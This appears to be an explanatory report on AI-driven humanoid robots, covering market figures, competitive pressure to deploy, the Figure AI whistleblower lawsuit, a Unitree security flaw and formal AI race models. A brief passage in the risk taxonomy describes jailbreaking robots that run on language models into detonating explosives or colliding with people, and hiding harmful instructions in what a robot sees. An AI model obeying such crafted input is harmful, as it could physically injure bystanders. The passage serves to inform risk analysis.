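# Competition and coordination in deploying AI-driven robots

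## Robots that run on general AI models: what they are and who deploys them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives, decides and acts through a physical body, such as a robot or a vehicle. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, four-legged patrol machines and humanoids, which have a head, a torso and two arms in roughly human proportions. Car factories have used mechanical arms since the 1960s. More recently, developers have begun to run robots on large general models of the kind behind chatbots, and a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, have begun to make humanoids in the thousands. These companies and their governments compete to deploy robots near people, since starting early brings customers and data, and they differ in how much harm they would accept in doing so.

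Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) admit in *Embodied AI* that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing, a way to set recent work apart from traditional robotics. They place embodied AI where two older fields, classical robotics and agentic AI, overlap. Classical robots have bodies but little capacity to reason, while agentic AI, software that pursues a goal through many steps, can reason to some extent but has no body.

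### From fixed programs to general models

An older industrial robot runs a fixed program. An engineer guides the arm through a series of positions, the controller stores them, and the arm repeats them. If a part lies five centimeters from its expected place, the gripper misses it. Sensors can correct small errors, but the engineer still has to write the rule for each correction. This rigidity makes the robot easier to make safe, because the engineer can list the arm's movements before switching it on, measure its reach and put a fence around it.

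A vision-language-action model is a general model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Perlo and colleagues describe the method as next-token prediction. A token is a small unit of data. In a chatbot it is usually a word or part of a word, and the chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. A robot's model takes in tokens from the camera image and from an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", then predicts tokens that represent movements, such as a small shift of the wrist or a tightening of the grip. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Some models output continuous numbers instead of movement tokens, but the loop is the same. The developer trains the model on images, text and recordings of robots at work, rather than writing rules for each object, and hopes that it will cope with objects and kitchens that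 weren't in the recordings.

Nobody can list in advance every movement that a robot running on a general AI model might make, so testing can only sample them. Engineers can guarantee limits on a robot's behavior with tools such as control barrier functions, which are mathematical constraints that keep a machine out of states marked as unsafe. But someone must first define "unsafe" in terms the controller can measure. This is easy for a minimum distance from a wall, but very hard for a rule against handing a knife to a toddler. The models also reason poorly about physics. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that developers are now combining them with world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action.

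### The date, the setting and the degree of autonomy

Deployment means putting a robot to work outside the laboratory, and the choices involved include the date and the setting. A fenced cell keeps people out while the robot moves. A shared workplace exposes adults to the robot, but they have had some training and know it is there. A public venue exposes strangers, including children, and a home adds stairs, pets and long hours with no technician nearby.

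The remaining choice is the degree of autonomy. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is at the low end. Further up, the robot acts by itself while someone watches and can take over. At the top, it acts with nobody watching. Teleoperation completes tasks that the model can't yet manage and also produces recordings the model can learn from.

A developer can trade these choices against each other. Deploying a robot earlier adds only modest risk if it stays behind a fence, but more if it works unsupervised in a family kitchen. Staged deployment means widening the setting or the autonomy step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the last. The early evidence has to be reliable because later installations can follow quickly. *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (Shi, 2026) reports that the first factory workstation from AgiBot, a Shanghai company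 and the largest humanoid maker, took about four months to go live, while later copies took one to two weeks each. A flaw missed in the first installation can therefore spread to dozens of others within months.

### Who makes them, and where they go

The table compares Counterpoint's figures for worldwide humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 with its figures for the third quarter, which the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). The third-quarter unit numbers are estimates, calculated by multiplying each maker's share by the total of 16,000.

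| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 (43%) | 28.8%, about 4,600 |
| Unitree | over 7,000 (31%) | 26.1%, about 4,200 |
| UBTech | about 1,000 (4.4%) | 19.8%, about 3,200 |
| Galbot | over 1,100 (5%) | 5%, about 800 |
| Booster Robotics | outside the top five | 5.3%, about 850 |
| Leju Robotics | 650 (2.9%) | outside the top five |
| All makers | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

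All six are Chinese, and American makers ship far fewer robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025 (China Daily, 2026). Counterpoint's estimate for Tesla was higher, at nearly 5% of the 2025 market, or about 800 of roughly 16,000 robots (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). China also leads in four-legged robots, with nearly 70% of global sales according to its industry ministry (Global Times, *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply*, 2026).

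One company can build a robot's body while another trains the model that runs it. Perlo and colleagues list Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T N1 among the notable models of 2025, along with open-source resources from the startup Physical Intelligence and from Unitree. Some large robot makers also train their own models. AgiBot planned to release its GO-3 model in autumn 2026, and Galbot has developed vision-language-action models for industrial work, according to Counterpoint.

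Most of these robots do not yet do a job that a person used to do. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that about 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint's breakdown is similar, with over 60% in entertainment, performance, research and data production, 13% in manufacturing, and 5% in warehousing and logistics. TechNode (2026) seems to contradict both, putting industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The most likely explanation is that its "commercial" category includes robots that companies rent out to perform at events, a large business in China.

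Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in humanoid robots in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint data in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). So humanoids are reaching the general public at least as fast as they are reaching factory workers.

### Why the counts disagree

Counterpoint's total for January to September is a little over 38,000. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects the country's makers to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. One ministry official gave that forecast in July (Xinhua, 2026, *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year*), and another repeated it on October 19 (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*).

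Part of the gap exists because the two figures cover different periods. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000, and the ministry's number will still be nearly twice as high. The ratio is much the same for the first half of the year, which involves no forecast. A vice-minister put Chinese production in those six months at over 40,000, according to Liu (2026), in *人形机器人将迎产业化关键节点 预计全年产量超过10万台*, while Counterpoint counted 22,000 shipments worldwide.

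If 18,000 robots are sitting in warehouses, few of them appear to be at AgiBot, the largest maker. Liao reports in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point* that AgiBot had made a total of 5,000 robots by the end of 2025, and Shi reports 15,000 by June. AgiBot therefore made about 10,000 robots in six months, compared with 9,700 shipped.

Much of the difference must come from who is counting and what they count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites an industry body, the China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, which put first-half shipments by Chinese companies alone at over 30,000, and another firm, Smart Analytics Global, which found 19,100 worldwide. Trackers also disagree about individual companies. For the same six months, IDC estimates that Unitree shipped roughly 5,000 humanoids, while Counterpoint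 estimates more than 7,000. With over 400 Chinese models on offer, the totals depend heavily on how many small makers a tracker follows and whether it counts child-size machines or torsos on wheels as humanoids.

The alliance's wider count explains about 8,000 of the 18,000-robot gap. The other 10,000 may reflect stock, an even broader definition, or robots that makers keep for their own training centers. Stock is plausible for makers other than AgiBot, because the alliance and the ministry agreed on about 20,000 for 2025 (CNMRA gives the alliance's figure), before production rose sharply. To reach 100,000, factories would have to build some 60,000 robots in the second half of 2026. Shipments are the better guide to how many humanoids are near people.

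### What today's robots do reliably

Humanoids can walk, run and dance through rehearsed routines, and they can repeat a narrow handling task on a well-arranged production line. The best recent evidence for factory work comes from AgiBot, which had eight of its robots load, unload and move parts around the clock for six days in June 2026 on a tablet computer line in Nanchang. Shi, whose article is based mainly on an interview with an AgiBot executive, reports that the robots were accurate to within one millimeter and told good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate.

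Those are good numbers for productivity, but they are much weaker evidence about safety. Eight robots running for six full days accumulate at most 1,152 robot-hours. By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* hours pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Here that is one accident every 384 hours, or about five in a working year of 2,000 hours. Nobody thinks the true rate is that high, but six days is too short a run to rule it out.

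Humanoid robots perform worse away from such lines. For *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), Reuters reporters visited a center in Liuzhou where people in headsets steer humanoids through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. A novice might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer 50. Because people were controlling the robots, some of those failures must come from the robots' hands and the remote controls rather than from weak AI. Executives and researchers told Reuters that the robots also struggle whenever a task departs from the programmed routine. "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working," said Tang Wenbin, who heads the robotics company Yuanli Lingji.

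His remark is also relevant to the shipment figures. A robot that performs a choreographed dance is running a fixed program on new hardware. An unknown share of the 38,000 humanoids count as embodied AI only because they could run a general model after a software update.

### How a robot's failure differs from a chatbot's

A robot's wrong movement can injure someone directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually passes through a reader, who can doubt it or ignore it.

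Switching the machine off may not help either. When an operator hits the emergency stop on an arm bolted to the floor, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays put. A two-legged robot stands only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a 60-kilogram robot's center of mass drops by 0.8 meters, the fall releases about 470 joules, roughly the energy of a 10-kilogram weight dropped from a second-floor window. Smaller robots do less damage, and many humanoids are small. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to IDC figures in CGTN (2026). But full-size robots are the ones that suit most adult work.

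Robots in public places also affect people who haven't consented to being near them. Chatbot users choose to open the chatbot, and factory workers have at least had a briefing, but a child walking past a robot in a theme park hasn't agreed to anything and doesn't know how far its arm can swing.

A maker can change every robot it has sold with one software update. Suppose an update introduces a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation. A single robot running nonstop would have the fault less than once a year. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If all of them ran at once with that fault, it would occur about twice an hour. Chatbot makers also update all their users at once, but a fault in a robot can make it knock someone over. The maker can send out a repair just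 as quickly, provided it notices the fault.

### A taxonomy of the risks

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social. Their list mixes harms that already happen with projected ones and gives no probabilities, so it works better as a checklist than as a ranking.

The informational risks are privacy violations and misinformation. Unlike a fixed security camera, a home robot carries cameras and microphones from room to room. It may also state falsehoods to people who have come to trust it. The paper lists the economic risks as the loss of manual jobs, wider inequality between those who own robots and those who don't, and a concentration of power among owners who no longer depend on workers. The social risks include discrimination, unclear liability when a robot causes harm, decisions that nobody can explain, and unhealthy attachment to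 machines.

The physical risks include deliberate and accidental harm. Deliberate harm is a concern because robots that run on language models share the models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get around safety rules. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which jailbreaking enabled tasks such as detonating explosives or deliberately colliding with people. Vision-language-action models are more exposed, because an attacker can also hide the harmful instruction in something the robot sees.

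Accidents have more varied causes. A developer may specify the wrong goal, or a part may break. The model may also misunderstand an ordinary situation, for example when a humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. There are several reports of more injuries at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived. Another cause is what roboticists call the reality gap, the difference between the simulations in which developers train many models and the places where the robots end up. A robot can pass every simulated test and still encounter a wet floor that the simulation left out. Developers find such cases by running the robot in the real setting, slowly and under supervision, for far longer than six days.

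## Why robot makers hurry, and how hurry reaches safety decisions

Long supervised trials would catch many of a robot's faults, but makers fear that rivals will overtake them in the meantime. A company that deploys early hopes to gain training data, customers, lower unit costs and money from investors. The first three gains are weaker than they look, but investors do provide money, often before the robots have done much work.

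### Training data

Chatbot developers could train on text from the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot movements. Brett Adcock, who heads the American humanoid maker Figure AI, considers data a tighter constraint than hardware or model design. He planned to spend at least $100 million on it in 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). Robots already in homes record data as they work. The robotics company 1X intends to learn this way from the homes of the first customers for its household humanoid, NEO, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

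Figure's methods suggest that a robot maker can get most of its training data, by volume, without deploying any robots. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that 210,000 people in 112 countries upload videos to the company each week, supplying 81 minutes of training data every second, the equivalent of 4,860 cameras running nonstop. Figure had just built its 1,000th Figure 03, its current model. Even if all 1,000 robots recorded day and night, the uploads would supply nearly five times as much footage. Figure also takes data from 51 outside producers, and a rival with enough money can presumably do the same.

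If simulation works, it weakens the advantage further. 1X claims in its advertising that a world model lets NEO cope with the changing light and clutter of a home. If that is true, NEO would have to learn from fewer real homes.

Video of people doing chores can't show how a particular robot fails, for example when a cup slips from its fingers or its foot catches on a rug. Only the robot itself can record those failures, in a real setting. Early deployment therefore gives a maker data that is hard to buy and that safety engineers most need to see. But a maker can collect this data with a technician standing by, so the need for it is a poor reason to leave a robot alone with a family.

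### Customers

A robot maker that enters a warehouse first can connect its machines to the customer's software and train the customer's staff, which makes switching to a rival expensive. So far, there has been little business to lock in. Agility Robotics has the longest commercial record of any humanoid company, yet it sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It had three robots at its flagship customer and commitments from nine facilities. It also had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027, but from a related party, meaning a buyer with existing ties to the company.

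Agility's rivals do not seem to have taken the customers instead. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working, according to Nexithon Technologies.

### Unit costs

A manufacturer's unit cost often falls by a roughly constant percentage each time it doubles its cumulative output (the total number of units it has ever made). If the drop is 20%, a maker with *n* times its rival's cumulative output has a unit cost of 0.8^(log₂ *n*) times the rival's. With four times the output, the leader is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the rival's. If the rival spends $20,000 on each robot, the leader spends $12,800.

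AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, about 20 times as many as Figure had built of its current model. The two companies are not on the same cost curve, because they make different machines and many of AgiBot's are small. If they were, AgiBot's lead of 4.3 doublings would put its unit cost at 38% of Figure's.

A good redesign can also cut costs more than a lot of production experience. The parts for a Figure 03 cost 90% less than those for its predecessor, the Figure 02, according to Koetsier in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a maker would need more than ten doublings, or roughly a 1,300-fold increase, to save that much. Figure had built far too few robots for that, so most of the saving must have come from changes to the robot's design and to how its parts are made, some of which a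 latecomer can copy.

Shared suppliers also help latecomers. Jay Li, a former engineer on Tesla's humanoid Optimus, has raised $11 million for Proception, a startup that will sell hands to humanoid makers (Popa, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Optimus engineer settles trade secret lawsuit and raises $11M*). As Proception's output grows, its costs fall, which helps all its customers, including those that started late. If half of a robot's cost is parts that both makers buy at the same price, the leader's overall cost in the example rises from 64% to 82% of the rival's.

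Tesla sued Li and Proception in June 2025, accusing them of exploiting its trade secrets, and the two sides later settled. Lawsuits can slow the spread of know-how between companies, but engineers keep changing jobs. Milan Kovac, the head of engineering for Optimus, left Tesla the week before it sued, according to Fortune (2025).

### Investors' money

Agility raised about $465 million when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. That valuation is roughly 7,000 times its annual revenue, if the second half of the year resembles the first. Figure (2025) announced in September 2025 that investors had committed more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion.

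Much of Figure's valuation rested on robots that two large customers, BMW and the delivery company UPS, had not yet deployed, according to *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a summary of a *Forbes* profile. Adcock had described a fleet of robots at BMW, but one robot was working while a second stood by to replace it during charging. A promotional video from June 2026 showed four robots at a BMW plant, but BMW said only one of them did the work. BMW did confirm that Figure's robots had helped build tens of thousands of cars and had moved about 90,000 parts.

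周 adds that two of the venture firms in the 2025 round did not have enough money for the shares reserved for them. They raised the rest through pools set up to invest only in Figure, and one firm accepted contributions as small as $100,000. People who invest on that scale can't send an engineer to inspect the robot, so they depend on the videos and documents the company shows them. One such document, a safety plan, is central to a lawsuit.

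### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, a robot safety engineer who had worked at Amazon, was Figure's head of product safety until Figure dismissed him on September 2, 2025. He sued the company over his dismissal on November 21 in federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure denies his account.

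Gruendel alleges that when he started in October 2024, he found no formal safety procedures, no risk assessments and no system for reporting incidents. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his first safety roadmap but told him they disliked written product requirements. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint on these points. Early in 2025, Adcock asked him what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel alleges that he wrote a second roadmap in response, and that Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version.

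Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that Gruendel's meetings with Adcock went from weekly to quarterly. Gruendel also alleges that investors saw a detailed safety roadmap in the summer of 2025, that it contributed to their decision to invest, and that Edelberg then gutted it. He warned the company's leaders that this could look fraudulent. Accounts of the sequence differ slightly. Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, writes that the roadmap was weakened after the funding round closed, whereas Robotics and Automation News describes the weakening as a way to speed up deployment and secure the funding. Figure announced the round two weeks after dismissing Gruendel.

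In July, Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02. He alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. He estimates that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The next day, a vice president told him he was getting a $10,000-a-year raise. Gruendel then wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injuries, but he says Adcock did not reply. He also wrote to Edelberg that staff had to be moved away from the robots immediately.

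Gruendel alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee standing beside it. The gash in the steel door was a quarter of an inch deep, according to the passage of the complaint that Gizmodo quotes. *Figure AI's Robot Cover-Up*, an article on the website Stork.AI, gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch, which is probably a mistake. Gruendel also alleges that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, that Figure dropped its plan to certify an emergency stop, and that Edelberg removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked.

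Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he was told at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. If he can prove that, Figure's shift in explanation will help his case, as will his raise and the favorable review that came with it. Figure could point to a June 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted by Kalil, in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach", but he was writing publicly about the battery while Figure still employed him.

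No trial had tested any of the claims as of December 6, 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). If one does, a jury could find for Gruendel without deciding whether a Figure 02 can break a skull, because of the legal grounds for the suit. One California statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG. Another presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, although the employer can rebut that presumption.

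Even if his force estimate is right, it shows less than the headlines suggested, because ordinary factory arms can also kill, which is why factories put fences around them. The more important question is whether anything reliably protected the people near the robot. Gruendel's allegations about missing barriers, weak emergency stops and untracked near misses are therefore more serious than his claim about the skull. They are also easier to check, since an investigator can find out whether the company has an incident log.

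The case is the most detailed public account of how competition might affect a safety decision inside a humanoid robot company. According to Kalil, Gruendel alleges that managers blocked several ways of reducing risk because these measures would make the robot look less impressive to investors. There is also evidence from outside the lawsuit that Adcock values speed. OODA Loop reports that he told an audience in 2025 that "we care about turbo velocity". Many companies talk like that, and the remark doesn't prove that Figure cut corners.

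### Robots in the home

1X and Figure both want to put humanoids in homes, and 1X opened orders first. Buyers can pay $20,000 for early access or subscribe for $499 a month, and the company promised the first deliveries in 2026, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. By May 2026, 1X had begun production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

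1X has kept to its date partly by making its robot, NEO, less autonomous. In October the Russian magazine Компьютерра wrote that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual reality headset controlled it (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026)). According to OODA Loop, 1X offers remote help at scheduled times for tasks that NEO can't do alone, and had not specified which functions would be autonomous at launch.

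Teleoperation makes an early launch safer in one respect, because a person can recognize a toddler or a hot pan that the model might misjudge. But it also lets a stranger see inside the home, and the robot needs a safe way to behave when the connection drops. 1X has also reduced the physical risk. NEO has a soft body and moves slowly (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), so it has less energy to put into a collision, whatever the software does.

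If an operator costs $20 an hour, 1X's $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours of help, with nothing left for the robot itself. 1X will therefore be under pressure to hand tasks over to the model as soon as it can. The launch date is public, but this more dangerous change could come months later in a software update, and customers may not notice it.

Figure has been slower to sell to households. In September 2026 it said its Helix 2.5 model had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, across 30 homes where it had not trained, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. If a chore consisted of five such tasks, and each succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would finish the chore about 6% of the time. The success rate doesn't measure collisions, and a failed task isn't necessarily dangerous, since a robot can fail at the laundry by stalling, without hurting anyone.

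Adcock nevertheless hoped in November that a Figure robot would be doing several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he said he couldn't promise this. He added that Figure would sell to consumers only after showing that the robots were safe and reliable. Rodney Brooks, co-creator of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks this is a long way off and would not leave a humanoid near his grandchildren, 周 reports. No one has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations.

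### Promised dates

A company can announce ambitious dates for years without putting many robots near people, as Tesla has. In June 2024 Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla would have more than 1,000 Optimus robots working in its facilities the following year. In January 2025 he said he expected several thousand by December. Outside estimates of Tesla's 2025 shipments fell well short of that, although trackers may miss robots that Tesla keeps for itself. In November 2026 Musk said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged and promised an authentic Optimus demonstration within a month or two. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he repeated his robot timelines to shareholders on December 3.

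Figure's production targets have slipped too. In February 2026 its factory was finishing a robot every three hours, and the company planned to reach one every 30 minutes within months, according to TBPN Digest. At the planned rate, a line running nonstop would make 1,000 robots in three weeks, but Figure didn't reach its 1,000th robot until November.

Missing a deadline disappoints investors but doesn't injure anyone. People can get hurt when managers insist on the deadline and engineers skip tests to meet it. Musk's overoptimism about dates is therefore weak evidence that Optimus is unsafe. If anything, it suggests that Tesla has so far postponed deadlines when the robot wasn't ready.

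### Falling prices and security flaws

Chinese makers compete harder on price. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in May 2024 at $16,000 and the smaller R1 in July 2025 at $5,900. That October, Noetix offered a child-size humanoid called Bumi for 9,998 yuan (about $1,400). Some of this price cutting makes robots less dangerous, because the cheapest models are also the lightest. An R1 weighs about 25 kilograms, and a Bumi about half that.

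A maker that has to save money on every unit will be tempted to save first on things that buyers can't see. A customer can compare prices and watch a robot dance, but can't easily judge whether its emergency stop has a backup circuit or its software is secure.

Unitree's robots had a serious flaw of this kind. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack on the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the company's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots encrypted their setup messages, but all of them used the same key, which researchers had extracted and published. An attacker within radio range could use the key to send a robot a false Wi-Fi name or password containing a hidden command, which the robot would run with full privileges. A compromised robot could then attack others nearby, so the attack could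 spread without further help. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

The flaw shows that a company can sell thousands of robots before outsiders find a basic mistake, and that one mistake can affect several models. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw to hurt people, or that price competition caused it; expensive products ship with bad security too.

### How little anyone knows about injuries

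The public evidence on humanoid accidents consists mostly of video clips and allegations. In February 2025 a Unitree H1 lurched toward spectators at a festival in China before guards pulled it back, and news reports mentioned no injuries. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Gruendel lawsuit as an incident or hazard (OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025)). That is reasonable for a list of warnings, but anyone who counts the entries to estimate how often humanoids hurt people will be including a disputed legal complaint.

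Records for older robots are better but still incomplete. Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States*, searched federal records by keyword and found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, most involving stationary robots. Those robots worked largely behind fences, so the number can't be applied to humanoids that walk among people.

Researchers need both the number of accidents and the hours robots have worked near people to calculate an accident rate, and makers rarely publish either. Robots may already have worked enough hours to estimate a rate. If 2,000 humanoids each work 2,000 hours a year, they accumulate 4 million hours, so one serious injury per million hours would mean about four injuries a year. But the hours are spread across companies and countries, and near misses are even harder to count. Gruendel alleges that he had to create an anonymous survey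 to learn about near misses at Figure, and that some colleagues preferred to tell him in person.

With so little data, a careful maker can't prove to customers that its robot is safer than a rival's, which weakens one of the main commercial reasons to spend money on safety.

### What an accident could cost the maker

Makers also have a strong reason to slow down, since one bad accident could destroy a young company. General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxi company Cruise 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. If a startup's humanoid robot injured a child in a customer's home, the startup would probably lose its orders, its insurance and its next funding round. Most humanoid startups have no parent company to absorb the losses.

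Suppose that six more months of testing would cost a company $50 million and cut its risk of a ruinous accident from 3% to 1%. A company worth $39 billion would avoid an expected loss of $780 million, so it should test. A company worth $500 million would avoid an expected loss of only $10 million, so it would launch without the extra testing, even though the risk to customers is the same. The example exaggerates the difference somewhat, because delay usually costs a large company more than a small one. But if an accident bankrupts the small company, the people its robot injured may get no compensation.

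Cash matters as much as value. Figure had over $2 billion in November 2026, according to Koetsier, so it can wait. A company with four months of money left can't spend six months testing, however cautious its engineers are. The humanoid startup Foundation Future Industries may have been short of cash. Its cofounder Michael LeBlanc has sued it, alleging that it dismissed him after he raised concerns about missed payroll, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). His claims are unproven and concern money, not safety.

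The threat of ruin from an accident is also less immediate than the rewards of being early. A funding round closes on a known date, while an accident may never happen, or may happen years later, when the managers who took the risk may have left. How far fear of ruin offsets those rewards depends on how close a company's rivals are and how much time it saves by being less careful. Researchers try to capture both factors in formal models of races.

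## How a race lowers safety: the formal models

A formal race model describes each competitor with a few numbers and one decision, how careful to be. The modeler looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of decisions that no competitor wants to change as long as the others keep theirs. A lot of later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In that model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI and risk a disaster that would ruin everyone. A robot accident is much smaller and usually hurts the robot's maker more than the maker's rivals, so the model needs some changes to fit robots.

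### A race with one prize

In the model, *n* teams compete to finish first. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

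A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is enmity. A disaster leaves every team with 0. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, but at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

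Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished behind its best rival by less than ε. The chance that the team's capability falls in that range is ε/μ, wherever the rival finishes. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

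The gain and the cost are equal when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if that number exceeds 1. If all the teams were more careful than this, each would gain by cutting a little. If they were less careful, each would gain by adding some precautions back.

With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, two teams choose *s* = 1 and there is no risk. Five teams choose *s* = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains from beating its best rival. But each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster.

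### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. A weak team takes more risk because it rarely wins, and so rarely faces the consequences of that risk. The strongest team still wins, and its average capability is *n*μ/(*n* + 1), which is 1.33 for two teams when μ = 2. With *e* = 1, its safety is half of that, 0.67, and the risk is 33%. For five teams, the average capability of the winner is 1.67, its safety is a fifth of that, 0.33, and the risk is 67%.

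If every team's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk is 42% with two teams and 67% with five, because the top two teams are usually closer together when there are five.

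The table adds two variations to these results.

| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

Reducing enmity or raising μ always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it. The one exception is when capability is private, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5. Going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that setting and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

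Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest in their model and that, with high enmity, public knowledge is the most dangerous. That ranking depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a two-state version, with a parameter called decisiveness that sets how reliably a small lead brings victory. Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners does less to raise the chance of winning. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their illustration, the ranking flips at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that, the main effect of public information is to show competitors when they are far apart, so that they compete less hard.

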